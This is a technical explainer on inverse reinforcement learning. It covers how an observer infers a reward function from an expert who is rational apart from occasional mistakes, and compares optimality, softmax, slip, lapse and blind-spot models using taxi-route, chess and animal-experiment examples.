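# Inferring rewards from experts who are rational apart from occasional mistakes

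## Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number, and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, an observer watches an agent, conventionally called "the expert", and looks for a reward function that would explain its choices. Stuart Russell defined the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) described the first machine-learning algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

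Inferring a reward from behaviour is useful partly because many people can drive or fly well but would struggle to write down a formula for the trade-offs they make. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known case in which engineers recorded an expert helicopter pilot, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features, and used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. A reward also applies to new situations better than a list of moves does. If the city closes a bridge, a memorised route across it is useless, but the preferences behind the route can still be used to rank the remaining roads.

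How much a wrong reward matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong reward is acceptable if the only aim is for a machine to copy the expert and the copying works. If the aim is to learn what the expert values, the reward itself has to be right, and it will be wrong if it treats the expert's mistakes as preferences.

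### A taxi driver with unknown costs

GPS records show each turn a taxi driver makes, but not what the driver is weighing, which might include time, fuel, stress and wear on the car. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used such records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. It described the driving as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a task that unfolds in steps.

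An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for which state follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Ziebart and colleagues used stretches of road as states (over 300,000 of them) and moves from one stretch to the next at a junction as actions. The MDP also has a distribution over starting states and a reward for each step. In the taxi case the rewards are negative, and they stop once the taxi arrives. Finally, the MDP has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so γ sets how much later rewards count.

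A policy is a rule for acting. For each state it gives the action the agent takes, or the probabilities with which the agent picks among several. To judge a single action one has to look past the next step, and the Q-value does that. The Q-value of an action a in a state s is the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

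where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that might come next.

Suppose the driver can reach the station by two routes of two roads each. The ring road has a reward of −2 and leads onto a link road with a reward of −5. The high street has a reward of −4 and leads onto a station road that also has a reward of −4. With γ = 0.9, the ring road has a Q-value of −2 − 0.9 × 5 = −6.5 and the high street has −4 − 0.9 × 4 = −7.6, so the ring road is the best action. An action's gap is the amount by which its Q-value falls short of the best one, so the high street has a gap of 1.1. The gap measures how much the driver loses by taking the wrong road once and driving perfectly from then on. Theorists often write the same quantity with a minus sign and call it the optimal advantage.

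### From choices back to costs

The driver picks roads knowing their costs, and the observer tries to infer those costs from the road network and the driver's choices. More generally, the IRL problem is to find the missing reward function of an MDP, given the rest of the MDP and either the expert's policy or a collection of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions).

No amount of data is enough to infer the reward without an assumption about how the expert's choices depend on it. Suppose a driver takes the ring road instead of the high street. If the driver always picks the route with the highest reward, the ring road has at least as high a reward as the high street. If the driver tosses a coin at each junction, the choice carries no information about the reward. If the driver has mixed up the two roads on the map, the ring road probably has the lower reward.

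Skalse and Abate call an assumption of this kind a behavioural model. They say that a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Practical methods use much simpler models, which usually assume that behaviour is perfectly optimal or a noisy version of optimal.

### An expert who never errs

Ng and Russell began with the optimality model, the assumption that every action the expert takes has the highest Q-value. In symbols, if π(s) is the action the expert takes in state s, then for every state s and every alternative a,

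Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a).

They turned these inequalities into conditions on the reward itself. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is the list of rewards, one per state. P_a is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, P_π is the same table for the expert's own actions, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the expert can expect from there on. Multiplying this by P_a gives the average value of the states that action a leads to, and multiplying it by P_π gives the same for the expert's action. The condition is therefore that the expert's action leads,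 on average, to states at least as valuable as those action a leads to. It is linear in the unknown R, so the observer has a system of linear inequalities, which computers can solve easily.

For the driver who takes the ring road there is one inequality:

cost(ring) + 0.9 · cost(link) ≤ cost(high street) + 0.9 · cost(station road).

This gives one constraint on four unknown costs. The costs (2, 5, 4, 4), (6, 1, 7, 0) and (0, 0, 100, 0) all satisfy it.

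The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards consistent with the observed behaviour under the stated assumption about errors, the assumption here being that there are none. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a formula that covers every member of it, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Choose any value for each state at each step, with zero after the last one. Choose any penalty of zero or more for each action the expert never takes. Then set

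reward = value of this state − expected value of the next state − penalty (if the expert never takes the action).

The penalties are the gaps, so an observer who trusts the optimality model learns that the actions the expert takes have a gap of zero, but learns almost nothing about how large the other gaps are. Those are bounded only by whatever limit the observer puts on the size of rewards.

One kind of reward is always in the set, and it is useless. Give every state the same reward c. Every state then has the value c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so every action leads somewhere equally good. The left-hand side of Ng and Russell's condition is zero for every action, and the inequality holds. With a constant reward every policy is optimal, including whichever one the observer happened to see. (For the taxi the constant has to cover the station as well. A flat charge per road that stops on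 arrival is not constant, and it favours routes with few roads.)

Amin and Singh show that varying the environment does not remove the problem. The observer could watch the driver in any number of cities, and a constant reward would fit the driver's behaviour in all of them. No method can always recognise true indifference without misjudging some agents with real goals, because an agent with a constant reward may behave in any way, including exactly as they do. Other rewards are ambiguous too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, and some changes, such as doubling every reward, never alter which policies are best.

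Ng and Russell's own remedy was to pick, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. This avoids choosing a constant reward, which separates no policies, and gives an efficient linear program. But the preference for large gaps is a heuristic that nothing in the driver's behaviour supports. A related method requires every gap to be either zero or at least some fixed margin. A constant reward still meets this requirement, since all its gaps are zero. Metelli and colleagues also show that, under this restriction, a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can shift the feasible set by a fixed amount.

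### An expert who errs at random

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), dropped the requirement that the expert be infallible. In their model better actions are more likely, and no action is impossible:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in the state. This is the softmax model, which also goes by the name Boltzmann rationality. The number β is the inverse temperature (Ramachandran and Amir write it as α), and it stands for the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. At β = 0 the expert picks at random. As β grows the model approaches perfect optimality.

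Dividing the best action's probability by another action's gives odds of exp(β × gap), so at a given β, how often a mistake occurs depends only on its gap. With the high street's gap of 1.1 and β = 1, a driver choosing between the two roads takes the ring road 75% of the time. Raising β to 3, or tripling the gap with β still at 1, increases this to 96%. Softmax experts therefore make a mistake less often when it loses them more reward.

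Ramachandran and Amir treat each recorded action as evidence about the reward. For each candidate reward, they multiply the probabilities of the actions and combine the product with the reward's prior probability. This yields a posterior distribution over all candidate rewards, whereas Ng and Russell's method returns a single reward. The actions can now be evidence against a constant reward. Suppose the driver takes the ring road on nine trips and the high street on the tenth. Under a constant reward, the driver is equally likely to take either road on each trip, and that sequence has a probability of about 0.1%. Under a reward that makes the driver take the ring road 90% of the time, its probability is 3.9%, about forty times as high.

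To test the method, they simulated two imperfect experts in randomly generated MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states. One was a learning program that they stopped just short of the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's did, and policies that lost less reward. Neither expert was a softmax chooser, which is mildly encouraging, but both had flaws built into the way they chose, unlike an otherwise perfect expert who has an occasional accident.

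Ziebart and colleagues found that applying softmax at each junction can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes run from A to B, and two of them share their first road. At the first junction, both roads have the same Q-value, so each gets half the probability. The half on the shared road is then split between the two routes that use it, so they get 25% each while the third route gets 50%. Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole routes, which makes equally good routes equally likely.

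Ziebart later developed the maximum causal entropy model, which extends softmax to sequences of decisions. The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy) in its choice at each step. This gives the same exponential formula as softmax, with Q-values that include future bonuses. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the bonus lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, and that "causal" entropy uses only information the agent has when it acts.

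Economists reach the same formula without assuming that the agent makes mistakes. In their dynamic discrete choice models, each option carries an extra random payoff that the observer cannot see, and the agent always picks the option that is best for it at that moment. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and the entropy model generate the same distribution of data if their scales match and the hidden payoffs follow a particular distribution. In that case, an observer who sees only states and actions cannot tell whether a driver makes random mistakes or chooses precisely for hidden reasons, however much data there is.

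Ziebart and colleagues tested how well such models fit the Pittsburgh drivers' real choices, using 7,403 trips they had held back for testing. On average, the softmax model's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 77.3% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 78.8% for the whole-route version. Drivers' mistakes may explain part of the remaining mismatch, but so may preferences that the 22 road features didn't capture.

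Suppose a driver takes the ring road on 99 trips to the station and the high street on the hundredth. Under the optimality model, the odd trip counts as much as all the others together because, as Metelli and colleagues observe, all that matters is whether the expert ever takes an action, however rarely. The two routes must then be equally good. An observer using the softmax model would fit odds of 99 to 1, which puts β × gap at about 4.6, and would conclude that the high street is worse by a definite and fairly modest amount. But the high street may be far worse, and the driver may know this and have missed the turning that day. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude an expert who explores with an "epsilon-greedy" policy, taking the best action except for an occasional random one. Models of sparse mistakes start from something close to that case.

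## What it means for an expert's mistakes to be sparse

An epsilon-greedy policy is one of several ways an expert can be nearly perfect. A taxi company might employ 95 excellent drivers and five bad ones, or 100 excellent drivers who all take the same wrong exit at one roundabout. Only a small share of decisions is wrong in either company, but an observer inferring the drivers' reward function has to treat the two sets of records differently.

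An expert's mistakes are sparse when the expert departs from optimal action in only a small share of steps, states or trajectories. Mistakes that are rare per step can still affect many trajectories. If a driver has an independent 1% chance of taking a wrong road at each junction, about 40% of trips with 50 junctions will include at least one wrong road (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). Discarding every trip with a mistake would therefore remove about 40% of the data.

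### Five forms of sparse mistakes

The simplest form is a random slip at each step:

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) · 1[a = a*(s)] + ε / |A|.

Here a*(s) is the best action in state s, |A| is the number of available actions, and 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. The slip rate ε is the probability that the expert slips at a given step. When the expert slips, they pick at random among all the actions, including the best one, so the chance of a wrong action is ε(1 − 1/|A|). A driver with two roads to choose from and a slip rate of 10% takes the wrong one 5% of the time. Some researchers, including Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, exclude the intended action from the random choice, in which case the same driver takes the wrong road 10% of the time.

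The probability of a slip doesn't depend on how much reward the expert loses by it. Suppose a driver who chooses by softmax takes the worse of two roads 5% of the time, so that β times the reward gap between the roads is about 2.9. If the gap doubles, the error rate falls to about 0.3%. A driver with a fixed 5% chance of slipping takes the worse road 5% of the time, whether it adds a minute or an hour. This model suits mistakes whose causes are unrelated to the choice, such as a phone ringing just before the turn.

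Mistakes can also fill whole trajectories. If a share ρ of trajectories is bad, a trajectory τ has the probability

P(τ) = (1 − ρ) · P_good(τ | R) + ρ · P_bad(τ),

where P_good describes an expert who acts optimally, or nearly so, for the reward R, and P_bad describes whatever the others do. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, give the example of a taxi fleet in which most drivers know the roads and drive honestly. A few are new and have the wrong costs in mind, and a few take detours on purpose to raise the fare. A dishonest driver may plan very well for a different reward, so the wrong turnings pile up on the same trips and look purposeful. Twenty wrong turnings in a row are then quite normal for a bad driver, whereas independent slips at 5% would almost never produce them. (The model that Zheng and colleagues go on to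 build nevertheless gives a reliability to each action, and not to each driver.)

A systematic deviation is one that the expert repeats whenever it meets the same state. If B is a small set of problem states,

π(s) = a*(s) when s is outside B, and π(s) = m(s) when s is in B,

where m(s) is some fixed action other than the best. The drivers who all leave the roundabout at the wrong exit, perhaps because of a misleading sign, fit this description. Their deviation is sparse among states. If most trips pass through that roundabout, it isn't sparse among trips.

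An observer who would rather not say anything about causes can simply limit the number of mistakes:

Σ_t 1[a_t is not a best action in s_t] ≤ k.

The k deviations may occur anywhere, even all at the same junction. Setting k = 0 gives the optimality model. With k = 1, the driver who took the ring road on 99 trips and the high street on the hundredth no longer has to be indifferent between the two, because the observer can count the hundredth trip as the one mistake. (Economists who infer people's preferences from their purchases count inconsistent purchases in a similar way.) A large enough k also allows for random slips. A driver with a 5% chance of error at each of 1,000 junctions makes 50 mistakes on average, and k = 70 covers them all more than 99% of the time.

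The slip rate may also depend on the state, in which case ε(s) replaces ε in the formula for random slips. A driver might slip on 2% of visits to an ordinary junction and on 30% of visits to a badly lit fork. The fork still differs from the roundabout with the misleading sign, because a slip at the fork leads to a random road, so the driver takes the right one 85% of the time. The softmax model also lets the error rate vary between states, but only through the gaps in value between actions. With a free ε(s), the driver can err often at a junction even when the wrong road is much worse.

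### What repeated visits can correct

Suppose an observer sees nine visits to a junction with two roads, and assumes that the road the driver takes more often is the better one. If the driver has an independent 5% chance of taking the wrong road on each visit, the majority is wrong only when five or more of the nine visits are wrong. The probability of that is

Σ_{j=5}^{9} C(9, j) · 0.05^j · 0.95^(9−j) ≈ 0.000033,

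where C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j visits out of nine. So the majority misleads the observer about 3 times in 100,000, while a single visit does so 5 times in 100. At the badly lit fork, where the chance of a wrong road is 15%, a majority of nine is wrong about 6 times in 1,000, and more visits would bring that down as well.

The expert makes a mistake on all nine visits to the roundabout with the misleading sign, and on the next 9,000 as well. More data of the same kind only makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

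Suppose 5% of drivers are bad and always take the wrong road. If nine drivers picked at random each visit the junction once, the majority is as reliable as when each visit has an independent 5% chance of a mistake. The majority is wrong about 1,500 times as often if one driver makes all nine visits, because the chance of error is then 5%, the same as for a single visit. A limit of k deviations gives no error probability, but it guarantees that the majority is right at any junction with at least 2k + 1 visits, because correct choices outnumber mistakes. With nine visits, the majority is right even if four are mistakes.

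An observer can't count on nine visits to every junction on a map as large as Pittsburgh's, which has 300,000 stretches of road. This is one reason to infer a reward instead of only tallying the choices made at each junction. If the same few preferences explain choices at many junctions, the observer can use them to tell that a choice at a rarely visited junction was probably a mistake.

### Blind spots and execution noise

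Systematic deviations often have a cause that the observer can model. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021), Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues study people and programs that can't see some feature of the situation. They call such a feature a blind spot and distinguish it from execution noise, the mistakes an actor makes despite seeing everything it needs to.

Their model describes each state as a list of features, such as the position and colour of an object. A vector b has a 1 for every feature the actor can't see and a 0 for the others. The actor receives an observation o, which is the true state s with the unseen features removed, and fills in the gaps to arrive at an implicit state ŝ. It then takes the best action for ŝ with probability 1 − η, and a random action with probability η:

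P(a | s, b, η) = Σ_ŝ P(ŝ | o) · ( (1 − η) · 1[a = a*(ŝ)] + η / |A| ).

This differs from the random-slip formula only in that the actor aims for the action that would be best in the world it imagines. The observer then infers a posterior distribution over b and η in the same way that Ramachandran and Amir infer a reward.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent in a 10 × 10 grid. The agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but couldn't tell the colours apart, and it took a random action 10% of the time. After 100 recorded steps, the method put 70% of the probability on the correct blind spot, colour. It estimated the noise poorly, giving 40% as the most likely value instead of 10%. The noise term was still useful. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time and the researchers fixed the noise term, η, at 1%, the method attributed the random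 actions to further blind spots that the agent didn't have.

They then asked people to cook in a mock kitchen. Each participant studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes and prepared 25 dishes from memory, with a one-minute look at the menu after every five. The researchers left the salt and sugar unlabeled so that participants could not tell which was which. Of 2,420 recorded actions, about 24% were errors. Errors involving salt and sugar made up 7.23% of all actions, and errors from forgetfulness, carelessness and similar causes made up 16.78%. The method identified the exact set of blind spots about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

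An error rate of 24% is hardly sparse, and the experimenters planted the blind spot, so we can't learn from the kitchen experiment how common blind spots are among experts. It does show that one person's record can mix repeated mistakes with scattered ones. A single blind spot can also cause many mistakes. The colour-blind agent, which tended to assume that objects were green, is missing one feature but is liable to go wrong whenever the object is red.

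Ramakrishnan and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the optimal policy and has a label for every error, neither of which an IRL observer has. Even with this information, they warn, a strong blind spot with little noise and no blind spot with a lot of noise may explain the same data, and the choice between them then depends on the prior.

### Sparse rewards and sparse policies

Reinforcement learning researchers also call a reward "sparse" when it is zero in almost every state, as when a driver receives a fare on arrival and nothing on the way. An expert may make many mistakes or none, whether the reward is sparse or given on every road.

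A sparse policy gives most actions a probability of exactly zero. Policies like this come up in Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), whose *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the entropy bonus of the maximum-entropy model with other bonuses for randomness. One of these is Tsallis entropy. In a simple case that also goes by the name sparsemax, the best policy is

P(a | s) = max{ (Q(s, a) − τ(s)) / λ, 0 },

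where λ sets the size of the bonus, Q includes future bonuses, and τ(s) is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two actions, the worse one has a probability of (1 − gap/λ)/2 as long as its gap is below λ, and zero above that. If the high street's gap is 1.1, a driver with λ = 2 takes it 22.5% of the time and a driver with λ = 1 never takes it.

A sparsemax expert often takes actions that are almost as good as the best but never takes a terrible one. This is nearly the opposite of making sparse mistakes, where the expert usually takes the best action but can take any action, including the worst. The sparsemax model gives serious mistakes probability zero, so if the records contain one, the observer must either reject every reward that makes it serious or give up the model.

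### Trembles and lapses

Economists were using random slips before IRL existed. Reinhard Selten introduced them into game theory in 1975 to fix a problem with equilibrium. If all players are perfectly rational, some situations in a game never come up, and equilibrium barely restricts what a player would do in them. A player can then plan a threat that it would be foolish to carry out. Selten supposed that at every decision point a player has a small probability of "trembling", or making an unintended move. Every situation can then occur, so the player needs a sensible plan for all of them. He let the probability of a tremble differ between decision points, like ε(s), and studied what happens as all these probabilities shrink to zero. He used trembles to choose between equilibria and made no claim about how often people slip.

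In 1994, David Harless and Colin Camerer used trembles to describe real choices. They were comparing theories of how people choose between gambles, each of which allows some patterns of choice and forbids others. Real people produce forbidden patterns, so a theory that makes no allowance for errors fails immediately. Harless and Camerer assumed that each person has a true pattern and departs from it on any one choice with the same small probability. If this probability is 10% and a person makes two choices, both match the true pattern 81% of the time, only the first is wrong 9% of the time, only the second 9%, and both 1%. Trembles can therefore explain a forbidden pattern that appears occasionally. But if one forbidden pattern is common and another that requires the same number of errors is rare, trembles can't explain the difference, and this is evidence against the theory.

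In psychophysics, which studies how people and animals perceive stimuli, the same kind of mistake is a lapse. An observer who can easily see that a light is on the right sometimes presses the left button anyway. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, write the classic lapse model as

P(right) = γ_R + (1 − γ_R − γ_L) / (1 + exp(−w · x)).

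The vector x holds the stimulus and other influences, and w holds their weights. γ_R and γ_L are the probabilities of a lapse to the right and to the left. If the two are equal, lapses are random slips with ε = γ_R + γ_L, but the remaining choices follow a softmax-like curve instead of being perfect. A lapse, like a slip, can be correct by luck.

Leaving lapses out of the model can seriously distort the rest of the fit, since the curve then has to account for errors on the easiest trials. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* explains that researchers who omit a lapse rate may also underestimate how good a person's strategy is, because every random guess counts against it. But including one may lead them to overestimate the strategy, because they can attribute its real flaws to lapses. The study therefore included lapses but used a prior to limit their rate. An IRL observer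 has the same problem when inferring rewards, since allowing a high slip rate makes it easy to dismiss any choice that doesn't fit.

### Chess blunders and the difficulty of the position

Studying how experts err requires a task with known right answers. Chess endgames are well suited to this because computers have solved every position with up to six pieces. The solutions are stored in a tablebase, which gives the result of each position under perfect play. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, define a blunder as a move that worsens the result a player could have forced, for example by turning a win into a draw. They collected 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an online server, mostly from games with three minutes per player, and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players. They left out positions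 that were already lost, where a blunder is impossible.

They measured the difficulty of a position by the share of its legal moves that are blunders. A simple formula roughly matched the players' error rates. Suppose each sound move is c times as likely as each blunder. In a position with n legal moves, b of them blunders, the chance of a blunder is

b / (c(n − b) + b).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the online players and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. The table below shows the error rates from this formula and compares them with those of a player who slips at a constant rate of 12.5% and picks among all legal moves on a slip.

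| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Online players (c = 15) | Tournament players (c = 100) | Constant slip rate of 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% | 11.3% |

Even with a constant slip rate, a player would blunder more often in dangerous positions, because a random move is more likely to be a blunder there, but the real increase is much steeper. To match the online players, the slip rate would have to be about 7% in the safest of these positions and 42% in the most dangerous. This supports a slip rate that depends on the state, and it means that even very strong players can make mistakes that are sparse on average but common in particular positions.

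Anderson and colleagues also tested how well difficulty, skill and time predict blunders. They took 600,000 decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Measures of difficulty alone gave an accuracy of 75%, the players' ratings gave 55%, and the time left on the clock gave 53%. Adding ratings and time to difficulty didn't help. The share of legal moves that were blunders gave 73% by itself. Skill does matter once the position is held fixed, since ratings gave an accuracy of 62% across 25 positions that each had more than 500 blunders. So an observer who wants to know which actions to distrust should consider the difficulty of the position before the expert's skill.

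All of this is consistent with softmax. If every blunder in a position has the same gap, the softmax model gives exactly the formula above, with β × gap equal to the natural logarithm of c, or about 2.7 for the online players and 4.6 for the tournament players. Distinguishing softmax from state-dependent slips would require checking whether worse blunders are rarer. The formula can't be used for this, because it treats turning a win into a draw the same as turning a win into a loss.

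In most positions stronger players blunder less, but Anderson and colleagues found several common positions in which they blunder more. In these examples the player to move had a forced win and couldn't do worse than draw, so the blunder wasn't a clever risk. Lowering ε or raising β always makes blunders rarer, so neither a slip model nor a softmax model can explain this pattern by greater skill. A natural explanation is that stronger players have learned a rule that works elsewhere but fails here, which would make their blunders systematic. Anderson and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they call the finding surprising.

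More recent work on chess suggests that it is hard to predict which blunder a player will make. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that predicts human moves for players of different strengths. For players rated below 1100, the move they made was among the model's top five predictions 86% of the time. But the model predicted too few blunders, and tended to predict a sensible move when the player had made a major error. *Otter* attributes this to blunders being rare and so having little weight in training, and says that all earlier models of human chess have the same weakness. This fits the idea that blunders are sparse, but it is weaker evidence that they are random, because a model can also miss a regular mistake if its training data contains too few examples.

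### Lapses that come in runs

Random slips are independent, so a slip on one step doesn't make a slip on the next more likely. Ashwood and colleagues tested this assumption with 37 mice. Each mouse turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern, at contrasts from 0 to 100%, was on the left or right of a screen, and earned water for correct answers. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, in which the animal is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own rule for choosing. After each trial, the animal stays in its state or moves to another.

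A model with three states predicted held-out choices better than the classic lapse model for all 37 mice, with accuracy 2.8% higher on average. In most mice, choices followed the stimulus in one state, called "engaged", and were biased to the left or the right in the other two. One mouse, followed over 5,040 trials, was engaged 69% of the time. It was right on 90% of trials when engaged and on about 60% otherwise. Its chance of staying in the same state from one trial to the next was between 94% and 98%, so its average stay in a state lasted roughly 17 to 50 trials.

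Runs like these weaken the majority vote. The mouse was wrong on about 20% of all trials. If those errors were independent and the mouse faced the same choice nine times, the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time. That rises to about 9% if all nine trials fall within one state and errors are spread evenly within each state. Ashwood and colleagues show that independent lapses and long runs can produce the same curve of choices against stimulus strength, so the observer can't detect this problem from total error rates and needs to know the order of the mistakes.

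There is some evidence of runs in people's mistakes too. Glukhova, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing the spotlight*, had 11 people, two monkeys and three mice steer towards one of two leaf-like shapes in a virtual meadow. All three species moved between more and less accurate states, which lasted from a few trials to several tens. The features of the task didn't predict the changes, which seemed to have internal causes. However, the researchers first smoothed the data over five trials, which alone makes neighbouring trials look alike, so the shorter runs may be a product of the smoothing.

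Direct counts of errors support the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Single‐Unit Activity in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe Reflects Reduced Error Monitoring* reports that 59% of people's errors came in clusters of two or more while their minds were wandering, compared with 38% while they were on task (p = 0.042). Clusters were also longer on average during mind wandering (2.45 errors against 1.46), but this difference wasn't statistically significant. *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* describes studies of long, repetitive tasks in which errors increased before an unusually slow response and performance improved afterwards. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, a review of research on pilots' fatigue, cites a study in which brain activity changed up to 20 seconds before an error.

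Of the five forms, bad trajectories come closest to describing a stretch of inattention, which can be treated as a short bad trajectory inside a good one. A state-dependent slip rate would also work, but the state would have to include the expert's attention, which GPS doesn't record.

Some lapses may not be mistakes. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained rats to choose between two actions on the basis of sights and sounds, then changed the size or probability of the reward for one action. Only the lapses towards that action changed. Inattention or clumsy movements shouldn't produce such a specific effect, so the researchers concluded that the rats were trying an uncertain option to learn how much reward it gave. This is evidence against treating lapses as random slips whose rate doesn't depend on reward. It is unclear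 how far the finding applies to human experts, since somebody who has driven in a city for 20 years has much less left to explore.

### Mistakes in the plan

Alanqary and colleagues distinguish three levels at which an agent can go wrong. It may briefly pursue the wrong goal, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", plan badly for the right goal, or carry out a step of a good plan wrongly. Only the errors in carrying out a step are random slips. Bad plans arise in their model because the agent looks a limited number of steps ahead, acts on what it has found, and then plans again. The number of steps varies randomly each time it plans, and the search is noisy.

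In one experiment, people watched an agent move through a maze to reach one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opened only one door. In one of the 16 animations, the agent locked itself out by using its key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem, when it should have collected two more keys first. As soon as it opened the first door, people realised that it wanted the red gem. A softmax model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. Over all 16 animations, the model with planning and action mistakes had a correlation of 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people, the highest of the models tested. When the agent had made only action mistakes, the softmax model and a version of the full model without planning mistakes did slightly better.

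The researchers designed the mistakes, so the experiment shows how people interpret planning errors, not how often experts make them. If planning errors are common, however, they fit poorly with all five forms. An agent that always looks two steps ahead would make the same mistake whenever it met the same maze, which is a systematic deviation. If the amount of planning varies, the mistake comes and goes, but each time it affects a series of steps. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. If they turn back after one step, it looks like a slip. If they walk to the bus stop first, they have made one planning mistake but perhaps 200 wrong steps, far more than a budget of 70 deviations allows.

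## How a single mistake changes the inferred reward

When a driver took the ring road on 99 trips and the high street on the hundredth, an observer using the softmax model inferred a reward gap of about 4.6 between the two routes. All 100 trips were alike, so the mistake was no worse than it would have been on any other day. But a driver can also make a mistake on a trip where the choice of route matters much more. How much that mistake changes the inferred reward depends almost entirely on how the observer models mistakes.

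### One hundred choices between two roads

Suppose a taxi driver makes 100 trips, each time choosing between a main road and a back road of the same length. Each kilometre on the main road is worth θ more to the driver than a kilometre on the back road, so the difference in value between the roads is θ times the length of the trip. We call this length the stake. The driver takes the main road on 99 trips of 1 km. On the remaining trip, which is 10 km long, a phone rings just before the turn and the driver takes the back road by mistake. An observer who sees the length of each trip and the road taken, but doesn't know about the phone, wants to infer θ.

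Under the optimality model, the 99 short trips require θ ≥ 0 and the long one requires 10θ ≤ 0. The only solution is θ = 0, so the driver appears not to care which road they take. A mistake on a 10-metre trip would also give θ = 0.

Under the softmax model, the probability of taking the better of two roads at stake x is σ(βxθ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. The observer can set β to 1 without affecting the fit, because softmax choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Doubling β would halve the inferred θ without changing any predicted error rate. For the same reason, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), an observer can't estimate β without a calibration reward, a reward it already knows.

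The usual way to estimate θ is to choose the value that makes the record most probable, or equivalently the one that maximises the logarithm of its probability:

L(θ) = 99 log σ(θ) + log σ(−10θ).

At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

99σ(−θ) = 10σ(10θ).

The left side is how strongly the 99 right choices together push θ up, and the right side is how strongly the mistake pushes it down. At the solution σ(10θ) is very close to 1, so σ(−θ) ≈ 10/99 and θ ≈ ln 8.9 ≈ 2.19.

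The fitted model describes the driver poorly. With θ = 2.19, it predicts that the driver takes the back road on 10.1% of short trips, or about 10 times in 99. The driver never did, which has a probability of about 1 in 38,000 under the model. The model doesn't explain the long trip either, since it gives that mistake a probability of about 1 in 3 billion.

The observer would get the same estimate from a driver who took the back road on 10 of 99 short trips and made no long trips. One mistake with a stake of 10 therefore counts as much as ten mistakes with a stake of 1. The table shows how the softmax estimate changes with the length of the trip on which the driver makes the mistake.

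| Length of the trip with the mistake | Inferred θ | Predicted error rate on 1 km trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 4.60 | 1.0% |
| 2 km | 3.88 | 2.0% |
| 5 km | 2.93 | 5.1% |
| 10 km | 2.19 | 10.1% |
| 20 km | 1.37 | 20.2% |
| 50 km | 0.06 | 48.4% |

If the mistaken trip is longer than 99 km, the estimate turns slightly negative. The observer then concludes that the driver prefers the back road, even though the driver chose the main road on 99 of 100 trips. More data would correct this, but slowly. If the mistake happens on a 10 km trip, it would take about 1,000 correct short trips to bring the estimate back to 4.60.

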